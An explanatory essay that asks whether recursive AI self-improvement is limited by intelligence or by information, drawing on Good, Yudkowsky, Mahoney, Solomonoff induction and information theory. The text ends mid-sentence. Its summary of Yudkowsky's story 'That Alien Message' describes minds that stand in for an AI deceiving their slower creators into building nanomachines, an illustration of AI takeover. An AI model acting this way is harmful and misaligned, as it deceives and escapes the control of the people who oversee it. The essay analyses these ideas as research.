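# Is AI self-improvement limited by intelligence or by information?

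## The question and its terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better system, which is then better at producing the next one. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, while people direct and check the work. Some insiders expect that people will soon no longer be needed for this. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved.

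People who take this prospect seriously disagree about what would limit it. Some think the limit is intelligence, the capacity to draw conclusions from what one already knows. Others think it is information, which someone has to collect through experiment, practice and contact with the world. If intelligence is the limit, each improvement loosens the limit on the next, and AI might improve rapidly within months inside a data centre. Progress could be much slower if information is the limit, because AI could then improve only as fast as new information can be collected.

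### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good had the basic idea in the 1950s. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that people would put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He later gave the argument the form in which people still cite it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

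1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends on the claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Design certainly takes thought, but it may take other things too. An engineer who designs an aircraft wing thinks hard and then tests the wing in a wind tunnel, because thinking has not settled how it will behave. Good knew this. In the same paper, the designers of the first ultraintelligent machine choose its parameters by "speculation, theory, and experiment", with the share of speculation highest at the start. The machine itself learns from experience, by positive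 and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and it can improve by "acquiring new equipment". Good's account therefore includes thought, experiment, experience and hardware, but he never says how much of each a round of improvement uses.

How much faster thinking speeds up self-improvement depends on what each round of improvement involves. If a round takes only a month of thinking, a machine that thinks ten times as fast finishes it in three days. If the round also requires a year of trials after the thinking, the same machine shortens it from thirteen months to twelve months and three days, which is too small a gain to call an explosion.

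The definition of *recursive* also matters. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires that a system get "better at getting better". Buying more memory does not qualify, though inventing a faster kind of memory might. He gives an example of self-improvement that soon stops, in which a program that optimises other programs for speed is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there are no further gains. Yampolskiy also lists as an open question whether recursive self-improvement could happen in an isolated system or would need contact with people and the outside world.

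In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) of Google DeepMind offers a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. Each successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue with each generation. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up without meeting this test. A field that keeps adding people, machines and data may advance faster every year even as each comparable advance takes more work than the last. Rapid progress in AI alone is therefore weak evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun.

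### Intelligence and information

Researchers have proposed many definitions of intelligence, but a modest one is enough for this debate. Intelligence is the capacity to draw conclusions from information and apply them, which includes choosing what to find out next. A researcher needs intelligence to pick a good experiment, and also needs the information that the experiment produces.

Sunehag separates intelligence from information by giving all systems the same limited input and comparing the performance each can reach with a given amount of computation. If two chess engines analyze the same position with the same computation and one plays better, the difference reflects intelligence. Giving the weaker engine a hint would spoil the comparison, because the two engines would no longer have the same information.

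A related term, sample efficiency, means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an overview of the current dispute in the AI publication Transformer, gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed to train its self-driving cars. The comparison somewhat understates the teenager's data, because it leaves out years of watching roads from the passenger seat. Sample efficiency is part of intelligence as defined above, but it is measured in data, which is one reason the two camps so often misunderstand each other.

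"Information" causes more trouble, because three different things go by the name.

In the argument over self-improvement, "information" usually means facts about the world that a system can learn from outside itself, through data, experimental results, feedback, or demonstrations of how to do a job. One example is whether a drug works.

In the theory that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, information is a reduction of uncertainty, measured in bits. If someone gives a statement probability *p* before learning that it is true, learning it conveys −log₂ *p* bits. The result of a fair coin toss conveys one bit, and fully expected news conveys none. The measure does not depend on importance, so the result of a drug trial with even odds also conveys one bit. I. J. Good used a version of this measure in his 1965 paper.

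Algorithmic information is a property of an object, such as a text or a table. Its usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the object.

These meanings can differ greatly, as Sunehag's example of the chess endgame table shows. The table lists whether best play leads to a win, a loss or a draw from every position with only a few pieces left. Because the rules of chess determine every entry, a short program can generate the whole table given enough computation, so the table contains very little algorithmic information. It also contains no facts about the world beyond the rules. Yet a player who cannot do the calculation is uncertain about most of the entries and gains many bits by reading them. (Theorists use the term "usable information" to account for a reader's limited computing power.) The claim that a computer "cannot create information"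 may therefore be true of one kind of information and false of another.

### One true hypothesis in 1,024

An example shows how intelligence and information are related. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 hypotheses is true, a researcher has no reason to favour any of them, and each experiment gives a correct yes-or-no answer.

A researcher who tests the 1,024 hypotheses one at a time needs about 512 experiments on average and 1,023 at worst. A better researcher first tests whether the true hypothesis is among the first 512. Either answer eliminates half the hypotheses, and each further experiment halves the remainder, so only one is left after ten experiments.

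No researcher, however intelligent, can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten experiments. Nine yes-or-no answers can form only 2⁹ = 512 different patterns, so some of the 1,024 hypotheses must share a pattern, and the answers can't tell those apart. A lucky guess may still find the right hypothesis sooner.

The researcher starts with log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no answer removes at most one bit on average, and the halving question removes a full bit every time. Testing a single hypothesis at first removes only about a hundredth of a bit on average, because the answer is nearly always the expected "no", so much of the skill in research is in asking questions whose answers the researcher can't predict.

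So intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, here by about 98%, but not below a minimum set by information.

The minimum number of experiments depends on which experiments are possible and what data the researcher already has. Halving works only if some experiment can test many hypotheses at once. If the question is which of 1,024 keys opens a lock, and the only experiment is to try one key, the clever researcher does no better than the plodder. But a careful reading of old results might rule out all but eight hypotheses, in which case three experiments are enough. The old results then already contained seven of the ten bits, and the researcher needed intelligence to extract them. The two camps disagree, among other things, about how much information of this kind remains to be extracted from existing data.

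In some problems the floor is zero, meaning the solver needs no further information. Sunehag describes a search that looks almost the same, in which the solver has a computer program that accepts exactly one string of binary digits. If the string has ten digits, trying every possibility may take 1,024 attempts. Each digit given as a hint halves the search, so three digits cut it to 128. But the hints only save work, because the program already determines the answer. The same is true of much of mathematics but little of medicine.

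The example shows what evidence would help determine whether intelligence or information limits self-improvement: how far present systems are from the floor, and how many resources each experiment takes. The example alone does not settle the question.

Distance determines how many experiments better intelligence could save. If today's researchers use 512 experiments where ten would do, it could cut the number fiftyfold. If they use twelve, even a perfect reasoner can save only a sixth. The time each experiment takes also matters. At a second each, 512 experiments take less than nine minutes, so a researcher with a fast laboratory may not need to be clever. Ten trials that take a year each, run one after another, last a decade. Good planning can sometimes shorten the wait. In the example, the researcher could number the hypotheses in binary, ask about each of the ten digits separately, and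 run all ten trials at once. Often, though, the design of one experiment depends on the result of the last, or a single experiment is slow. Transformer observes that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing, and both camps mostly accept delays of that sort.

Distance and cost will also vary by subject. An AI company can test an idea about AI training on its own computers, but it can't test a drug or a battle plan there.

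### How the two inputs can combine

Economists' terms for how inputs combine also apply here. Two inputs are *substitutes* when more of one can make up for less of the other, and *complements* when more of one makes the other more useful. An input is a *strict bottleneck* when output cannot rise without more of it, however much the other inputs increase.

Intelligence and information can stand in all of these relations within the 1,024-hypothesis example. They are substitutes when the goal is to find the true hypothesis, because better thinking replaces hundreds of experiments. They look like complements when each researcher can run only a fixed, small number of experiments before guessing, because an extra experiment helps a better researcher more. Going from eight experiments to nine raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50% for the researcher who splits the set, but by only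 about a tenth of a percentage point for the one who tests hypotheses one at a time. At the floor, where a researcher already uses as few experiments as possible, information is a strict bottleneck and further intelligence adds nothing.

Neither camp is therefore likely to be right about everything. Intelligence may be able to replace data well above the floor but not close to it.

### The main positions

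I. J. Good treated intelligence as the limit on self-improvement. So do later scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own research and soon outstrips humanity. Mahoney argues, in a proof that Yampolskiy summarises, that a program can gain very little knowledge by rewriting itself.

Reed (2026) argues in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* that the limit is information from the real world, because AI cannot get good at most tasks without practising them, and in most fields only wide deployment will supply the data for practice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the writer Herbie Bradley have defended similar views. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that automated researchers would invent far more sample-efficient ways of learning, so a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion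 without stopping it. Reed had already objected that sample efficiency cannot help where the relevant data does not exist.

Reed and Davidson are partly answering different questions. Reed doubts that automated AI research would soon yield superintelligence in every field, from drug discovery to running a large company. Davidson starts with AI that improves at AI research, and only then turns to the rest of the economy. He also distinguishes shortages of data from shortages of computing power, and thinks a shortage of computing power could very plausibly block an explosion driven by software alone. But AI researchers use much of their computing power to run experiments, and experimental results are information. A laboratory without enough computing power for its next experiment also lacks the information that experiment would produce, so Reed's side could fairly count some of Davidson's shortages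 of computing power as shortages of information.

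## The view that intelligence is the limit

People who see intelligence as the limit on self-improvement claim that humans extract only a small part of what their observations contain. They accept that no machine, however intelligent, can deduce facts that its data leave open, but they think the data leave far less open than people suppose. If so, a better mind could make a lot of progress before it needed new observations.

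The best-known case for this view is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the risks from advanced AI.

### A message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Astronomers record the changes as binary digits. The changes stop after about a month and a half and 4,194,304 digits. The whole message is half a megabyte, the size of a small digital photograph.

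The analysts have no key to the code, so they look for regularities. Successive blocks of 32 digits resemble each other, and the sequence roughly repeats after 512 blocks, which suggests a picture with 256 rows of 512 cells. But cells differ less from their neighbours in the same row than from those in the next row, which would be odd in an ordinary picture. After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other is that it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a simple local rule. To guard against theories that only fit data their inventors have already seen, the scientists show bright students just the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

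A second picture arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 digits rule out the leading cellular automaton theories and fit small movements in the five-dimensional space, which physicists describe with equations. The third picture, after another ten years, shows how the movements speed up and slow down, and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected. By then the physicists have worked out many of another universe's laws of motion, mostly from the first three pictures.

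The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. The humans eventually get onto the senders' internet, read their physics papers and trick a sender into mixing proteins that assemble into tiny machines. By then, half a billion years have passed for the humans since the two sides began to talk, but only three days for the senders. The humans are meant to represent an AI, and the senders to represent us.

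Yudkowsky concludes that people waste nearly all of what they observe, and that even Einstein was "a million light-years" from using his evidence efficiently.

Yudkowsky's story is not evidence, because he chose the laws of the other universe and decided that the geniuses would find them. Two of its details also complicate the moral. First, the humans think about 60 billion times as fast as the senders (half a billion years against three days), so they spend ten years of a whole planet's effort on each picture while about five thousandths of a second pass for the senders. That much thinking would take a lot of resources. Second, before the humans can act in the senders' world, they need much more information than the pictures contained. They get it from the senders' own papers, and learn more from the experiments reported there than the senders did.

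### The ceiling

Yudkowsky agrees with people who have told him that a finite amount of data must limit what anyone can deduce from it. He says that one more binary digit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, which is also why the 1,024 hypotheses required at least ten experiments. He adds that a repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a digit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

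He complains that people hear "limit" and imagine a low one. In principle, the 4,194,304 digits of a single picture could single out one hypothesis from a number of hypotheses that takes more than a million digits to write down. Real pictures contain far less information, because most of their pixels are predictable from neighboring pixels, but even far less would be enough to distinguish among a very large number of hypotheses.

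To describe a reasoner that wastes nothing, Yudkowsky turns to Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a clear account of it, which comes to this:

1. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data.
2. Before seeing any data, give a program that is *n* binary digits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A ten-digit program gets 1/1,024, and a twenty-digit program gets about a millionth.
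3. As the data arrive, discard every program whose output conflicts with them.
4. To predict the next digit, add up the weights of the surviving programs that output a 0 and of those that output a 1.

The weight of a string of data *b* is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) over the shortest programs ρ whose output begins with *b*, where ℓ(ρ) is the length of ρ. For instance, after ten zeros in a row, the method predicts another zero, because "print zeros forever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros and then ones".

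The method learns quickly. Suppose that a program of *K* digits generates the data without any element of chance. The weights of all the programs initially sum to at most 1. Each time the method makes a wrong prediction, it discards the programs that were wrong, which held at least half of the remaining weight. After *K* mistakes, at most 2⁻ᴷ is left. The true program's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so it is the only program left, and the method makes no further mistakes, however long the data continue. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a slightly looser bound of about 1.4*K*. If a one-kilobyte program generated the pictures in the story, the ideal reasoner would mispredict at most about 8,000 digits, out of more than four million in the first picture alone.

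This bound only limits wrong predictions, though. Rathmanner and Hutter point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that a reasoner that averages over its hypotheses can predict well without ever identifying the correct one. If two theories make the same predictions about everything it observes, both can keep their weight forever. For example, an ideal reasoner might predict the fall of every apple in an orchard and still be undecided between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity.

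No computer can carry out the method exactly, either. Some programs run forever without producing another digit, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so a machine never finishes checking which programs fit the data. It can get closer to the ideal answer by running more programs for longer, but it can't tell how close it is. No other computable method can do as well as the ideal. For any such method, there is a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The method will be wrong about every digit of that program's output, even though the program is only slightly longer than the method itself. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the general result that every computable procedure makes infinitely many errors on some sequences.

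Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence (a mind far beyond any human one) will never come close to the ceiling. His argument requires only that people are very far below the ceiling and that machines can close some of the gap.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky also offers an example from our own universe, which has drawn more criticism than the story. He imagines a superintelligence that updates its probabilities using Bayes' theorem and watches the world through a webcam. He claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the leading one, compared with Newton's mechanics. He adds that the first frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

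One frame gives the apple's position, two give a speed, and three give an acceleration, by the formula (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁)/Δt², where the y's are the distances fallen and Δt is the time between frames. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts from rest in the first. It has fallen 5.45 millimetres by the second frame and 21.8 by the third, so its acceleration is 10.9 millimetres divided by (1/30 second)², or 9.8 metres per second squared.

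So the fall itself yields one acceleration, which could be off by nearly a fifth if each position is accurate to half a millimetre. The machine also has to measure it in pixels per frame squared, because it has no information about how large an apple is or how long a frame lasts. Checking whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame, because a curve of constant acceleration passes through any three points.

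Relativity's corrections are far smaller than these errors. Near a body of mass *M* and radius *R*, they are roughly GM/(Rc²) of the Newtonian effect, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface, that is about 0.7 parts in a billion, or a small fraction of the width of an atom over a fall of 21.8 millimetres. A sharper camera alone would not reveal the correction, because the machine has to infer the strength of gravity from the same fall, and a very slightly different strength would account for the correction.

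*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, examines the claim at length. It grants that two frames in which the apple has turned slightly might reveal that objects exist in three dimensions, since the middle of the apple shifts more than its edges and parts of its surface disappear from view. A third frame reveals that motion can be non-linear. Further frames quickly become less useful, and it is hard to see what frame 21 would add to the first 20. More pixels need not help either, since a 400-megapixel photograph of a dark room taken with the lens cap on still shows nothing.

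titotal argues that even Newton's law of gravity could not be worked out from the webcam video, because the law is about masses attracting each other and the video never shows that. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of a nanometre, apparently because the calculation leaves out a division by the apple's mass, but the conclusion still holds.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

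The webcam records apples falling side by side, not towards each other. This could be because the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or because the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's theory, the machine must assume that an object outside the picture is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from even further away: a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit, and the slight bending of starlight near the Sun.

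At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that the two sample pictures, of an apple and some grass, are computer-generated. The software contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so no reader could have found either theory in the pictures.

Several commenters objected that this trick ignored most of the information in a photograph of a real apple. Such a photograph also shows shading, refraction in drops of water and colour fringing from the lens, and they argued that the fall may be the least informative thing in it. They suggested, for example, that the machine could work from the behaviour of light to the laws of electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. titotal answered that a webcam records only three totals for each point, through red, green and blue filters, and that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers. titotal seems to be right, at least about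 an ordinary webcam. The commenters would have had a better case if the machine had a spectrograph, which does record a spectrum.

### Whether relativity is simpler than Newton's law

One commenter made a more interesting reply, that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same fall, so the fall isn't evidence for one over the other. Which theory ranks first must then depend on which is simpler, and the commenter doubted that Newton's obviously is. Einstein's field equations take up one short line. They look complicated to people who learned flat geometry first and curved geometry late or never, but a superintelligence might find both geometries equally natural.

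titotal replied that Newton's formula needs far fewer symbols and far less code, and that anyone who had to simulate an apple in a room would use neither theory and simply enter a constant downward force. The commenter objected that the length of a law and the length of a program that solves it are different things. By the end each had given some ground. titotal accepted that relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who already knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, though not for a machine with three pictures. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim at all.

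Neth's account of Solomonoff induction suggests why they couldn't settle the matter. The length of a program depends on which operations the programming language treats as basic. Relativity is short in a language with curved space built in, but can be long in another. One can even design a language in which "ten zeros and then ones" is shorter than "zeros forever". Defenders of the method reply that reasoners who start with different languages come to agree as data accumulate, which is true of the ideal method. But a difference of 100 binary digits in length changes the starting odds between two theories by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and three frames that both theories predict equally well leave those odds unchanged. Neth also shows that the approximations a real computer could run may never come to agree.

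Another commenter argued that a program that reproduces the webcam's pixels must describe the camera, the light and the apple as well as the laws of physics, and that those descriptions are probably much longer than the laws. The method penalises the program's total length, so it might well select clumsier laws if they shorten the description of the scene.

### Listing a hypothesis and knowing it is right

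Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different claims. In his sentence about the apple, Yudkowsky makes a claim about *listing* hypotheses, that a better mind would think of the right one early. titotal read it as a claim about *knowing* which hypothesis is right, so that the machine would rank Newton's gravity near the top and give relativity a decently high probability from the pictures alone. The arithmetic above refutes the claim about knowing, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim about listing, since mathematicians invented curved geometry before physics had any use for it, and a machine could do the same.

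Listing hypotheses can be trivial, however. As titotal remarks, a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equation. A machine that lists every program in order of length will eventually reach relativity, but if the theory takes 100 binary digits to state, there may be about 10³⁰ programs ahead of it. The list is useful only if it ranks the right hypothesis high enough for somebody to test it.

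In another essay of the same year, *Changing the Definition of Science*, Yudkowsky describes how this might go. The superintelligence sees an apple fall and notices that the distance grows with the square of the time. It invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. Those laws let bodies act on each other instantly at a distance, which it finds suspicious, so it looks for a theory in which influences travel from place to place. It supposes that there is a maximum speed and comes to think that general relativity "might be worth testing", so even here the reasoning ends in a proposal for an experiment.

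In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that singling out the right hypothesis takes most of the evidence needed to be confident in it. Picking the correct hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. Raising its probability from about even to 99% takes only about seven more. So a physicist whose evidence led him to the right equations probably also had enough evidence to be confident in them. Einstein, who was sure of general relativity before astronomers had tested it on starlight, may therefore have been less arrogant than he sounded.

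One reader objected that Einstein could have been lucky. Many theorists have been just as sure of theories that turned out wrong, and if enough of them guess, somebody will guess right. The argument is also hard to apply to the apple, because it covers a mind whose evidence has narrowed the field to one theory. The machine at the webcam has a long list of theories that all fit its evidence, and knowing that the right one is on the list gives it no reason to be confident in any one of them.

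People may still overestimate how much evidence a discovery requires. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where physicists add one empirical correction after another to Newton's theory until someone unifies the corrections into Einstein's equations. Those physicists would insist that no mind could have derived the equations from the orbit of Mercury alone, but they would be wrong to assume that their route was the only one. The example is a fair warning against assuming that a discovery required every experiment people ran, though it doesn't establish how many were necessary.

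Self-improvement depends mostly on listing promising ideas to test. An AI that redesigns its own learning algorithm does not have to know beforehand that a change will help, because it can make the change and measure the result. Suppose one in 50 of today's ideas for improving AI succeeds, and a better researcher could raise this to one in five. The average number of tests per success would fall from 50 to five, even though the researcher still could not be certain that any particular idea would work.

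Even at five tests per improvement, the speed of self-improvement depends on how long each test takes. If a test takes a day, an improvement that used to take seven weeks takes less than one. If it takes a month, the improvement takes five months instead of more than four years, which is a large gain but still too slow for the explosion that I. J. Good had in mind. Listing better candidates can't reduce the number of tests below one per improvement. To go lower, an AI would have to know that a change works without testing it, and the apple example suggests that such knowledge depends on having the right data. Yudkowsky's case therefore supports rapid self-improvement much more strongly where tests are quick than where they are slow.

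### What the thinking costs

Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited computing power, so it is a poor guide to what a physical machine can extract from its data. A machine that could check a billion billion programs a second would need about 40,000 years to try every program of 100 binary digits, and each further digit doubles the time. One commenter on titotal's essay guessed that the laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, but a kilobyte is 8,000 binary digits, far too many for such a search.

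Checking a single program can also be slow. Readers of the forum LessWrong quickly solved a puzzle inspired by Yudkowsky's story, and a member then posted a harder one, *Challenge*, which asks for the short program that generated a file. That program takes nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. At that rate, a solver who had narrowed the possibilities to a million programs would need about 19 years to run them one at a time.

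No intelligent being searches like that. Einstein and the physicists in the story used mathematics, analogy and taste to skip nearly all the candidates. The argument depends on how far such shortcuts can go, which is unknown. The ceiling shows that the data may contain the information, but it gives no reason to think that a machine of any realistic size could extract it.

Limited computing power also makes some experiments worth running even though their results could, in principle, be deduced, because the experiment takes fewer resources than the calculation. Engineers often test a wing in a wind tunnel for this reason. If computing power were unlimited, an experiment would be worth running only if its result were still in doubt after every possible calculation.

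In AI research, thinking and experimenting use the same processors. A company that runs more automated researchers, or lets each of them think for longer, has fewer processors left for the experiments those researchers propose. Yudkowsky's geniuses did not face this tradeoff, because they had ten years between pictures and could use all of that time to think.

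## Can a system cut off from new information improve itself?

The physicists in Yudkowsky's story went ten years between pictures and still made progress. A *closed system* receives no outside information at all after it starts. Some critics of recursive self-improvement argue that mathematics rules out lasting progress in such a system, however intelligent it is. If they are right, an AI in a data centre with a fixed stock of data would soon stop improving and could resume only if it received new information.

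The critics rely mostly on two theorems, one about the length of programs and one about Shannon's measure of information. Both are true, but they limit self-improvement only if a system needs more of the quantities they cap to become more capable.

### A million rounds add about 20 bits

The first theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. It is defined as K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where *x* is the object, *U* is the computer, *p* is a program and |p| is the program's length in bits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it. Changing the programming language changes these figures by at most a fixed amount that does not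 depend on the object.

Matt Mahoney, a data compression specialist, brought this measure into the debate about self-improvement. In a mailing list post, *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) listed several arguments against recursive self-improvement, including that a computer program can't write a program more complex than itself.

It is nearly true that a machine can't build one more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc, another member of the list, asked readers to imagine a machine that builds a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. The copy does the same, and so on forever. These machines are all different, but only finitely many machines are as simple as the first or simpler. So some machine in the line must be more complex than the first, which means that at some point a machine built one more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), replying in the same discussion, agreed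 but added that this growth is limited, because the complexity of a program's output can't exceed the complexity of the program plus that of its input, give or take a small constant.

Mahoney later worked the argument into a draft paper, which Yampolskiy summarises. In the paper, a goal is a rule that gives every output a score, and one program improves on another if, roughly, it scores higher after some running time and does not fall behind for good. A program counts as recursively self-improving if it can write a successor that improves on it, the successor can do the same, and the sequence never ends. The limit on complexity then follows in a few steps:

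1. Version 1 writes version 2, version 2 writes version 3, and so on.
2. Anyone who has version 1 and the number *n* can therefore produce version *n*, by running each version in turn and stopping at the right one.
3. A program that does this needs only a copy of version 1, the number *n* and a short loop.
4. So K(version *n*) is at most K(version 1) + log₂ *n*, plus a constant and a few digits to mark where the number ends.

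A million rounds of self-improvement add only about 20 bits (log₂ *n* ≈ 19.9), less than a computer uses to store three letters of text. A billion rounds add about 30 bits.

Yampolskiy takes the result to imply that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. That follows if knowledge means algorithmic information, but under Mahoney's own definition the score can still keep rising. Suppose that the goal is to print large numbers, and that version *i*, when it runs for *t* steps, prints *i* times *t*. Each version beats the one before it, indefinitely, though only the version number changes. Mahoney announced the draft in the thread *A model of RSI* (2008), where he mentioned that he had written a "rather trivial" self-improving program to go with it. A program like that shows that performance can keep improving even when complexity is capped, though nobody would call it an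 intelligence explosion.

The cap is also high for present AI systems because it includes the complexity of version 1. A language model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits. The model's complexity may be well below that, but the cap still leaves a lot of room for successors that are no more complex than the original.

### Complexity and ability

Yudkowsky gave the fullest answer to arguments of this kind in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), where he argues that greater complexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for greater ability.

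Adding complexity to a system is not enough to improve it, because random noise is as complex as any data of the same length. Adding the results of a million coin tosses to a chess program raises its complexity by about a million bits but does not make it play better.

To show that high intelligence does not require high algorithmic complexity, Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe on a computer with unlimited memory. Life evolves there, and eventually a civilisation of superintelligent beings fills the universe. This civilisation and everything it has learned have a complexity of about 400 bits, because a 400-bit program produces them. A single human brain has a far higher complexity but is far less capable than the civilisation.

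One result does seem to connect complexity to ability. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every program whether it will ever stop, and a program that solves it for all programs up to a certain length can't be much less complex than that length. Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't show a system must take in complexity from outside to solve harder problems, because the result only sets a minimum complexity, and meeting it doesn't guarantee the ability. A program of a given complexity can solve cases up to about that length at most, and almost all programs fall far short of that limit, so raising it would not help them.

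He also doubts that observation could teach a closed system any mathematics it could not have learned alone. Given enough memory, the system could list every experience it might have and its reaction to each. That list would already include seeing a proof written in the sky. Looking at the real stars mainly tells an observer where in the universe it is.

Yudkowsky concedes more here than he seems to. Earlier in the essay, he explains that the laws of physics may take few bits to describe, but picking out the Earth from everything those laws produce could take about as many bits as listing the position of every atom on it. In that sense, "where you are" includes most of what people call facts about the world, such as which genes a mouse has and what a company's customers want. The 400-bit civilisation could be superb at mathematics without knowing any of these facts.

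The example also relies on unlimited computing power, as Solomonoff induction did. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a closed system running on a laptop might be much more limited in practice.

### Running time

Mahoney also listed the argument that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy presents a version of it as a proof by contradiction. Suppose that a program can't solve a certain problem but can rewrite itself into one that does. The rewriting is then part of how the original program solves the problem, which contradicts the assumption that it can't. Yudkowsky jokes that, by the same reasoning, Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

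The proof works only if "can solve" means "would solve eventually, given unlimited time", so it doesn't cover improvements in speed. For example, one simple way to sort a million names compares every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A better method sorts small groups and merges them, which takes about 20 million. Both methods fit in a few lines of code and produce the same list, so they hardly differ in complexity, but the second needs about 25,000 times fewer comparisons. A program that found the second method by thinking about the first would have improved itself without any new information.

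The same point came up later on the forum LessWrong. A Twitter user called Anton had argued that no program could write one more intelligent than itself, because a more intelligent program must be more complex. The post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* rejects that premise. The rules of ideal reasoning fit into a short program, whereas a full description of a bad reasoner may have to include all its mistakes.

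One commenter suggested, more charitably, that Anton may have meant a program that is already the shortest one able to predict as well as it does. A better predictor would then normally have to be longer, and the program could not write one longer than itself by more than a constant. This version of the argument holds up, but, as another commenter replied, the AI systems people write are very unlikely to be the shortest possible for their level of skill.

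Other commenters thought Anton had left out running time. One compared two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, one after a single practice game and the other after 10²⁰. Their source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games, so they have almost the same complexity. But only the second can play Go well without a long period of further training.

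A fair objection is that speed is not the same as intelligence. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, separates the two because a slow computer with enough time and memory can compute anything a fast one can. He also estimated what speed alone might do. If a program matched a human, and the computing power that a given sum buys kept growing at the same rate, then ten years later the same program would work 1,000 times as fast and could take a college course in ten minutes. Hall admits that it is hard not to consider such a mind more powerful than a human one. Speed certainly helps a system that has a deadline or has to pay for its computing.

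### What processing cannot add

The second theorem, the data processing inequality, is a more serious obstacle. It concerns *mutual information*, the number of bits that one thing conveys about another. Let *M* be a fact about the world, *X* the data that bear on it, and *Y* anything a system works out from those data. If the system has no other contact with *M*, then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X).

Processing data cannot make the output more informative about a fact than the data were. Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and a trial gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The verdict provides about 0.53 bits of information about whether the drug works. An AI can rewrite the trial report a thousand times, argue with itself about it, or train a successor on the result, and it will still have at most 0.53 bits. A second, independent trial of the same quality would raise the total to about 0.74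 bits.

However, *X* has to include everything the system already knows. An AI that has read all published chemistry may have a lot of information about a drug before anyone tests it. The inequality also doesn't show how much of the information in the data a system has already extracted. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) points out that two methods can obey the same limit and differ greatly in what they find.

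Zenil illustrates this with a record of *n* positions, exactly one of which contains a mark. A reader with a limited budget looks at only the first *b* positions. On average, this gives the reader

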